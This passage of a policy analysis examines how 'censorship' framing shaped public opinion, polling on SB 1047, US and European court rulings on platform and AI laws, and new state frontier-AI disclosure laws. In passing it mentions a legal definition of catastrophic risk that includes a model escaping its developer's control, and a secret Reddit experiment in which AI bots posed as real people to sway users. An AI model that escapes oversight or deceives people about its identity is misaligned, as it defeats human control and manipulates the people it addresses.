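Whether people call something censorship also depends on their party. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them the headlines were false. Even among people who agreed they were false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want them removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Many people may call something censorship because of their politics, and if so, hearing the word from a campaigner would mostly confirm what they already thought.

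LSE's *Americans' support for freedom of speech depends on who's doing the speaking* reports experiments in which some people learned that the media had described a speech as advocating violence. Their tolerance fell about as much as it did when the speech really advocated violence. The experiments tested labels on speeches rather than laws, but the result is a reason to take inaccurate labels seriously.

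Writers can also add the word "censorship" when they report a poll's results. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51 percent of American adults wanted the government to restrict false information online, down from 55 percent in 2023. Support for restrictions by technology companies fell from 65 to 60 percent. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published an article on the decline titled *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (Calvert, 2025). The title does not indicate that a small majority still favoured government action.

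### Public opinion in Brazil and Britain

Polls suggest that censorship framing did not defeat PL 2630 by turning most Brazilians against platform rules. A poll that a deputy cited on 2 May 2023 found 78 percent in favour of platform responsibility. Eighteen months later, researchers from Oxford and Munich surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that Brazilians were among the strongest supporters of moderation. In Brazil, 86 percent wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence, compared with 63 percent in the United States. Only 9 percent of Brazilians thought users should be free to post offensive content to criticise certain groups, the lowest share of any country.

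This result does not measure support for PL 2630, which the survey did not mention, and incitement is an easy case for removal. Across the ten countries, 30 percent of respondents gave governments the main responsibility for a safe environment online, while 35 percent chose platforms and 31 percent chose individual citizens. Many people who wanted threats deleted therefore did not see this as mainly the government's job.

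The averages also hide divisions among Brazilians. Average support for protection from misinformation is relatively high in Brazil, but a notable share of people there want no moderation at all, according to Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, an analysis of responses in the United States, Brazil and other countries. A deputy could have had most constituents mildly in favour of rules and a smaller group strongly against them.

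British opinion was similar once age checks began in July 2025. Within days, the polling company YouGov found that about seven in ten Britons supported the checks, though only about a quarter thought they would be effective in keeping children away from pornography. Opponents could have made more of that doubt. Less than 1 percent of the population signed their repeal petition. People may prefer a rule they think will not work very well to no rule, especially when it is meant to protect children.

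### Rival polls on SB 1047

Between May and September 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both used polls, which put support for the bill anywhere from 28 to 78 percent.

Supporters of the bill polled first. According to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. The survey found 77 percent in favour. Its question said companies would have to "test for safety risks before releasing them" and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid. It gave no argument against the bill and did not mention its costs. In September, YouGov used almost the same words with registered voters across the United States for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus*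 (2024), and 78 percent were in favour.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different result in August. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported 28 percent support and 46 percent opposition. His question described a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". He told respondents that the law would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected such rules to drive investment and jobs out of the state. The question did not explain the bill's purpose. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

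Senator Wiener called this a "manipulative push poll question", meaning one that spreads an argument while claiming to measure opinion. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill. She had a point about the fines and the agency, since the bill at the time did contain penalties and a new state office. But a model came under the bill at $100 million in spending, and a company able to spend that much is hardly a small start-up.

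The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter AI rules, tried to include both sides in its poll questions. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as supporters' concerns, and "red tape" and harm to small developers as counterarguments. AIPI had an interest in finding high support, and critics complained about its earlier polls. In September it therefore co-wrote a question with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. That question, in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, gave the opponents' argument first, that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI.

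| Survey, 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9 to 12 August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11 to 13 September | Safety duties, no objections | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13 and 14 September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The joint question is the fairest benchmark because a supporter and a critic both accepted it. Compared with that benchmark, leaving out the objections raised support by 16 points, and leaving out the bill's purpose lowered it by 34 points.

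Some of the 34-point gap in support may have other causes. The Chamber's poll offered a "neutral" answer, which 26 percent chose, while only 13 percent gave no opinion in the joint poll. If those extra 13 points came from supporters and opponents in the joint poll's proportions, about 9 were supporters. Sampling error could account for up to 5 more. That leaves about 20 points for the wording and the preceding question about jobs. The level of opposition also suggests that these had an effect, because it was 21 points higher in the Chamber's poll, although a neutral option should have lowered it.

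A change in opinion over the summer is unlikely to explain the Chamber's 28 percent, which came between two much higher AIPI results. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* found 65 percent support in early August, and AIPI found 70 percent later that month.

Framing in the strict sense should not get credit for all twenty points. The students in the Klan experiment learned about the same rally whichever story they watched. The Chamber's respondents were told about a law that fined small start-ups, which SB 1047 would not have done, so they were partly judging a different law. The Chamber also led with one of the bill's least popular parts, a new state division to oversee the rules. In July, 53 percent had supported that division, while 74 percent had supported safety measures for advanced models.

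Answers about who should regulate AI also vary with the wording of the question. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state handling of AI policy by 51 to 25 percent. The joint poll asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47 percent said yes, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports a later poll in which 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and half of Republicans opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. When a question said that such a ban could weaken protection for children online, 68 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should not stop the states.

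The survey questions about SB 1047 included arguments about jobs, start-ups, open-source AI and weapons. None called the bill censorship, and hardly anyone did in the lobbying letters either. The results show that one-sided wording can move opinion on a complicated AI bill by 20 points or more, but they don't show whether a free speech argument would have moved it more or less than one about jobs.

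### Persuaded voters or worried legislators

An experiment measures people's answers seconds after they read a description, often of a subject they have barely considered. Outside the experiment, the effect has time to fade. In later work, Chong and Druckman spread competing arguments over time and found that people tended to side with whichever they had heard last. By that reasoning, Google timed its notice well when it put it on its homepage the day before the planned vote on PL 2630.

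National opinion changes much more slowly than answers to a loaded question. Between the two Pew Research Center surveys, prominent Republicans campaigned against the "censorship" of Americans, and Trump signed an order that used the same word. Support for government action against false information fell by 4 points. The campaign may not have caused even that small drop, but it may also have kept support from rising.

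Another limitation is that the participants are students and members of online panels rather than legislators. Legislators have usually heard the arguments many times from lobbyists and colleagues, and they take a public risk by voting. A frame could therefore influence legislators who find it silly, if they believe that enough voters take it seriously.

Most voters did not care much about AI. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent of Californians could not say how their legislators should vote on SB 1047, even after reading arguments from both sides. Asked how a representative's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 47 percent said it would make no difference, 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16 percent said they would be less likely. AIPI described AI as less salient than other political issues. Newsom could veto a popular bill at little risk,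 since the people who cared most about it included investors and companies that wanted it defeated. These opponents were an intense minority, but they had money and access and did not need to raise fears of censorship.

In Brazil the intense minority consisted of voters, mainly Bolsonaro's supporters, and the online scoreboard showed them which deputies to press. Luciano Alves, for example, came out against the bill under a flood of comments. The majority in the polls gave deputies like him little protection because the people in it were not writing to them. Pressure from the minority fits the Brazilian evidence better than a change in public opinion, although both could have played a part. Separating the two would require polls on the bill from before and after Google's campaign, along with deputies' private views.

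An intense minority does not always win. Britain's repeal petition faced a government with a large majority, and politicians who opposed age checks risked being accused of neglecting children. Brazilian deputies faced no comparable accusation in 2023.

Campaigners for AI rules have begun trying to show individual politicians what quiet majorities think. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, polled the district of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in Congress. Its *TOP-PPP Poll* (2026) reported that most voters there opposed his efforts to weaken the state's protections against catastrophic AI risks. The group wrote the questions with a purpose, as the Chamber had in 2024, so the result deserves the same suspicion. It may still worry a congressman more than a national poll would, because it covers people who can vote him out.

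## What courts have decided about the censorship claim

Courts can reject a censorship claim that persuaded legislators, or uphold one that did not. Brazil's deputies dropped PL 2630 after opponents called it censorship, and two years later the Supreme Court imposed some similar duties on platforms. In 2026 Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that undress people in photographs, and no court has yet decided whether the ban violates free speech.

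Judges assess each clause separately, asking whether it restricts speech more than the constitution allows. In the United States, companies often sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing the law while the case continues. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. A judge's refusal to grant an injunction is therefore not a finding that the law is constitutional.

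The outcome also depends heavily on how strictly the judge reviews a clause. Strict scrutiny applies to content-based rules. The state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that fits it reasonably closely, and many laws pass.

### Laws against censorship by platforms

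In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws against what their supporters called censorship by social media companies. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the views they expressed, and Florida limited platforms' power to ban political candidates. The federal appeals court for Texas upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation was "censorship" and not "speech", according to Blake Reid's blog post *NetChoice’s First Amendment Litigation Adventures Approved for a Second Season*. Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the companies, argues that the legislatures were the ones trying to censor.

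On 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court voted nine to none to set aside the appeals courts' rulings on both laws because neither court had analysed the challenge properly, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The trade association NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law entirely, not just as it applies to one company. The challenger must establish everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Nobody had worked out how these laws applied to services such as direct messaging or online payments.

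Four other justices joined all of Elena Kagan's opinion, so she had a majority on the speech question as well. She wrote that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia). The same reasoning limits online safety laws, because if a platform's choice of posts is its own speech, a state that dictates which posts it must remove also interferes with that speech.

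### Orders to remove content

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive fakes of candidates when users reported them close to an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos with AI, challenged the laws, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655, California's deepfake law, on 5 August 2025. He ruled that Section 230 overrode the whole statute, not that the statute violated free speech, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. States cannot pass laws that conflict with it, but Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. The ruling therefore does not indicate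 whether the federal Take It Down Act is constitutional.

The censorship claim fared better against the companion law, AB 2839, which directly barred people from distributing deceptive election content. In October 2024 Mendez blocked most of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and the following August he struck it down on First Amendment grounds. California appealed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) asked the appeals court to side with the challengers, so Musk and his allies were not the only objectors.

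Minnesota has enforced a comparable ban on election deepfakes since 2023. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who asked for the suspension had waited 16 months to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Such a ban was therefore void in California but enforceable in Minnesota, although the appeals court had not disagreed with Mendez about free speech.

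The Brazilian Supreme Court reached the opposite result on platform liability, ruling 8 to 3 on 26 June 2025 that Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law was partly unconstitutional. Under Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The article's stated purpose was to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship, but the court found that it protected users' other rights too little.

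Until Congress passes a new law, platforms can be liable for many kinds of unlawful posts once someone notifies them, even without a court order. They must also act on their own initiative against the mass spread of serious crimes, such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and the sexual abuse of children. For those crimes, they are liable for systemic failures, not for missing a single post. The justices still require a court order for defamation and similar offences, where a politician might otherwise use a notice to get criticism deleted.

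That exception addresses the over-removal objection in the cases where that objection is strongest. For other offences, a platform that receives a doubtful notice still has a reason to delete the post.

### Reports that require an opinion

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the state attorney general twice a year, but it did not require them to remove any posts. The companies had to report whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. A company that left out or misstated something important risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

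A district judge refused to block California's law, reasoning that the reports it required only described existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on 4 September 2024. In response to the state's argument that the law was only a transparency measure, Judge Milan Smith asked, "transparency into what?" The judges applied strict scrutiny because a company that reveals whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation is taking a position in a political dispute. They found that California could have informed the public by requiring less of companies. For example, the state could have asked whether a company moderated a category without asking for a definition, or asked for a sample of removed posts.

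X also argued that officials hoped the publicity would push companies into changing their rules. The judges took the likely pressure into account but refused to consider officials' motives. Much of the public argument over censorship, including the US congressional reports on the DSA, is about what officials secretly wanted, and evidence of motive would count for little in a case like this one.

The free speech group FIRE (2024) had told the court that the First Amendment "equates compelled speech with censorship". If that applied to every duty to report, the broadest version of the censorship claim would become law. The ruling was narrower. X had not appealed against the duty to publish its terms of service, and the judges left open whether the state could require companies to report changes to those terms or explain how their automated moderation works. California settled the case in February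 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement to report on controversial categories.

Three weeks before the X ruling, the same three judges had blocked part of another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. It covers online services that children are likely to use, and it required them to write reports on risks to children, including exposure to harmful content, with plans to reduce those risks. The judges held that this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", according to *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. The ruling was one of the over-removal claim's strongest results in court. On its reasoning, a state can restrict speech without naming any forbidden post, by making a company judge what is harmful and reduce it.

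The rulings allow a company to withhold reports on how it treats the categories of content that users argue about most, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it applies its rules fairly. Some of the people who complain loudest about biased moderation would benefit from those reports.

### Reports of facts

In 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company, tried to extend the X ruling to AI developers. California's AB 2013, in force since January, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

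On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction against California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. xAI argued that the state was trying to influence its models' output by targeting their training data. Bernal found no plan in the statute to "regulate or censor models" and reasoned that a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on enough medical data to be reliable. He treated the required training-data summaries as commercial speech, meaning speech connected with a sale, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

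Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state asked for more than it needed. He also left several of xAI's complaints about vague wording for later in the case.

xAI has a good argument on appeal. Bernal relied on the idea that the summaries help people decide which model to use. In the X case the appeals judges had rejected a similar test, pointing out that the political affiliations of a company's managers might also influence customers, and that a state could not demand those under a lenient standard. California's better answer is that a dataset's source and size are facts about a product, while a definition of hate speech is an opinion. Most of the twelve topics fit that description. The duty to describe how a developer cleaned its data, and for what purpose, comes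 closer to the line, since a developer might have removed material it considered racist or false.

California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI asked the judges on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and they had not ruled ten days later, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Their ruling will bear on every AI transparency rule in the western states.

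### Age checks

Age checks have done well in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the adult entertainment industry challenged a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in June 2025. Earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny to comparable laws, but the majority used intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, so the burden on adults was only incidental. It also held that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

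That reasoning is based on material that children have no right to see, but they do have a right to see most posts on a social network. The federal appeals court for Florida still applied the decision to a state law that restricts younger teenagers' social media accounts. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), called the result "unrestrained censorship". Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law plainly unconstitutional. The critics' argument is strong here, because adults now have to prove their age to take part in ordinary political discussion.

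California's children's code has a milder rule, which requires companies to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. A district judge blocked it, assuming that companies would have to collect more private data. The Ninth Circuit lifted that part of the injunction in March 2026 (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The judges noted that a company could avoid estimating ages, and that the state had produced evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting extra data.

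The same ruling revived much of the code. NetChoice had argued that the whole law was content-based because companies had to examine their content to find out whether the law covered them. The judges replied that it could cover a ticket seller or a payment app simply because many children used the service. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge but had not described the full range of the law's applications. Many provisions took effect on 3 April, according to *April 3 Update* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The legislature had passed the code unanimously more than three years earlier, so the litigation had delayed even clauses that NetChoice could not defeat.

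A related case in Britain concerned identity checks. The Online Safety Act requires the largest services to let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the government's thresholds for that group, fearing that they would include Wikipedia and expose volunteers who write under pseudonyms, some of them in dangerous countries. The High Court dismissed the case in August 2025, before Ofcom had decided which services belonged in the group. Mr Justice Johnson added that the ruling was no "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia, and that Wikimedia could sue again if they did.

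### Product design

Legislators are increasingly regulating features, such as feeds that keep children scrolling, rather than posts. A 2024 California law stops platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice argued that the law was content-based because it was aimed at social media. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and left most of the law in force, blocking only a clause on displaying the number of likes.

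Rules on design can still fail if companies cannot tell what they forbid. The 2026 ruling on the children's code kept the injunction against the code's limits on using children's data and on "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate people's choices. Both prohibited conduct that was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The state gave sexual exploitation and the promotion of tobacco, alcohol or gambling as examples, but the judges asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. Since the law referred to a single child, a service with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of any one of them. The court accepted a complaint about vagueness similar to the one critics make about the duties in the British and European laws.

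In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective products in a lawsuit by a woman who said the platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. The JOLT Digest reports that the judge refused a new trial on 9 June because the verdict concerned design features, not content.

The distinction between design and content is useful but hard to maintain, because Moody treats the selection of posts as expression and a feed is a selection of posts. A company might therefore expect the First Amendment to protect a feature that is too much its own work for Section 230 to cover. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila's 5 August order refusing several injunctions casts doubt on whether courts will accept that argument.

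### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law regulates a tool, but whether it applies depends on what the tool's images show. It defines "nudify" as altering or generating a realistic image of an identifiable person to depict an intimate part that the original did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Three women whose photographs the same man had altered testified for the bill, and xAI's Grok had already produced a very large number of sexualised images.

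xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, calling it a content-based restriction that covers far too much. Its examples include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, Gizmodo reported. These are not silly objections, because a satirist can have a legitimate reason to draw a governor in a loincloth, and xAI complains that a company could break the law without meaning any harm.

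The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any free speech interest in the images belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI. It also argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional uses, a concession that would matter a great deal in a facial challenge.

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an injunction against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling was a victory for the state, as the attorney general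 said, but it did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, and on 9 September Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

Minnesota may have benefited from being in a different judicial circuit from California. In the X case, the federal appeals court that covers California treated the loss of free speech as irreparable harm in itself, so a company with a plausible claim had little more to prove. In Minnesota's circuit, the state could cite decisions requiring separate evidence of harm even in free speech cases. With the same facts and delay, xAI would probably have got further in California.

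### The results by type of rule

| Type of rule | Clause | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal order | AB 2655, election deepfakes on platforms | Struck down, August 2025 | Conflict with Section 230 |
| Compelled opinion | AB 587, reports on hate speech and misinformation policies | Blocked, September 2024 | Free speech, strict scrutiny |
| Compelled opinion | Children's code, risk reports | Blocked, August 2024 | Free speech |
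| Factual disclosure | AB 2013, summaries of training data | In force, appeal pending | xAI not yet likely to win |
| Age check | Texas law on sexual websites | Upheld, June 2025 | Passed intermediate scrutiny |
| Age check | Children's code, age estimates | Injunction lifted, March 2026 | Too little evidence for a facial challenge |
| Product design | Personalised feeds for minors | Mostly in force | Law as a whole not content-based |
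| Product design | Children's code, data use and dark patterns | Blocked, March 2026 | Vagueness |
| Product design and content | Minnesota's nudification ban | In force, appeal pending | Delay and no irreparable harm |

Clauses in the table fared worst when they required a company to judge lawful speech. This pattern is less solid than it looks, because the same three-judge panel decided four of the nine rows. It heard the X case and the first appeal on the children's code on the same day in July 2024. Companies also choose which laws to challenge and where. Courts blocked or struck down four clauses, but only two because judges accepted a First Amendment objection to their effect on speech. A news report that a court has blocked or struck down a "censorship law" may therefore describe a decision about federal power or unclear drafting.

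### Lawful in Europe, void in the United States

California modelled its children's code on a British one, which the UK data protection regulator has applied since 2021. Both codes expect companies to assess risks to children and put children's best interests first. American judges blocked California's required risk reports as compelled speech and found "best interests of children" too vague. The phrase is familiar in Europe from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has never ratified. American family law uses it to decide what is best for one child at a time, and the judges saw no way to apply it to every child who might use an app.

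The larger difference is in the legal test. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as protecting other people's rights. Judges weigh a rule's benefit against its harm to speech, and they do not presume a rule invalid because it concerns a particular subject. American judges start by presuming that content-based rules are invalid, and they treat forced speech much like forced silence. Europe also has no equivalent of Section 230 to stop a legislature from making platforms liable for illegal posts.

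X persuaded American judges that California could not make it report how it defines hate speech, yet it files quarterly reports with Ofcom on suspected hate and terror content. The reports to Ofcom are less a matter of opinion because they cover content that British criminal law already defines, but some of that content would be lawful in the United States.

European judges sometimes accept the censorship argument. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to delete hateful posts after a user reported them. It accepted the over-removal claim without relying on American doctrine, reasoning that the short deadline and heavy fines would encourage companies to delete lawful posts too.

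No court has tested the DSA in an equivalent way. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that the duties on the largest platforms violated its fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. That case involved an online shop and duties concerning matters such as product recommendations and an archive of advertisements. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok won a case over the fee that pays for their supervision, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set it. None of these judgments decided how far the duty to reduce risks to civic discourse can go before it restricts lawful political speech. X's pending appeal against its fine may not decide that either, because it is about checkmarks and data access.

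4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued the British regulator Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They argue that Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment and that it has no authority over American companies without operations in Britain. Ofcom claims sovereign immunity, which protects foreign public bodies from most lawsuits in American courts. The court could accept this defence without deciding whether the Online Safety Act respects free speech. If 4chan wins, Ofcom would find it hard to collect fines in the United States, but it could still ask a British court to make internet providers block the site in Britain.

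## Rules for frontier AI since SB 1047

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure, and their opponents' recorded objections are much more about cost and scope than about speech. The censorship charge was instead made against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, which the federal government accused of forcing AI to produce false results.

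### Three laws built on disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model has become dangerous, what they do if it has, and how they protect its weights from theft. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

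SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, but the state can fine the company up to $1 million per violation for not following it. Big Brother Watch objected that Britain's rules on terms of service would have the state back whatever a company chose to write. That objection has less force here, because a safety framework is mostly about testing and security. But it still applies if a company promises in its framework that its model will refuse certain questions about pathogens, because the state can then penalise the company for letting the model answer. The company can change its promise, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

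The law is about "catastrophic risk". According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary before the final vote, the harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form does not count.

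SB 53's most direct restriction on speech, which few people have discussed, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule resembles ordinary consumer protection law because it concerns what a company says about its own product.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, so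 New York's requirements may diverge from California's.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections.

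| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
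| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### What opponents of the three laws said

In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told legislators that they would oppose SB 53 unless it was amended. In their letter, which the Assembly committee printed with some cuts, they argued that the bill should cover small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. They also said that the reports might expose trade secrets, that the whistleblower rules duplicated existing law, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error. The printed text contains no free speech argument. Chamber of Progress, the only group to raise the First Amendment in the ten texts against SB 1047, also opposed SB 53, but the committee did not print its reasons.

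Lobbyists' letters don't cover the whole debate, so a legislator may have mentioned speech on the floor. That is very unlikely to have changed the outcome, since the state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and the committee had approved it 10 to 0.

The committee's staff warned that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, particularly when they have personal information about the person they are talking to. They described a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots posed as real people to change users' minds, including one that claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The law's definition of catastrophic risk nevertheless leaves out persuasion and propaganda. The committee did not say that legislators had omitted them to avoid a fight over free speech. Another possible reason is that the governor's working group had advised legislators to concentrate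 on dangers that earlier technology did not pose. The omission removed the easiest target for a campaign portraying the law as censorship.

In New York, Governor Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while the amended law, in the New York State Senate's text, sets them at $1 million and $3 million. Industry and the governor therefore weakened the act considerably without needing to call it censorship.

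Illinois's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. Two years earlier, OpenAI had argued that the federal government, not California, should handle the most serious risks. SB 315 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and a company that already publishes a framework for California loses little by publishing one for Illinois. These facts may explain OpenAI's support better than a change of principle would.

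### Colorado and the charge of "false results"

Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive US law on algorithmic discrimination, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It covered AI systems used in decisions about jobs, education, loans, health care and housing. Developers and businesses using their systems would have owed a duty of care to avoid discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact.

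On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's, which it said might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups (Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025)). The order took the second phrase from the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered only unlawful differential treatment or impact, but left out the word "unlawful".

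This charge extends the censorship complaint against platform laws, which is that the state makes companies delete true or lawful statements. Here the complaint is that the state makes a company's product say something untrue, which is closer to compelled speech. The slogan "woke AI" covers both this complaint and a separate one, that developers build their own politics into their models without being legally required to. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. The pictures were plainly false, though presumably well meant, and no state had required them.

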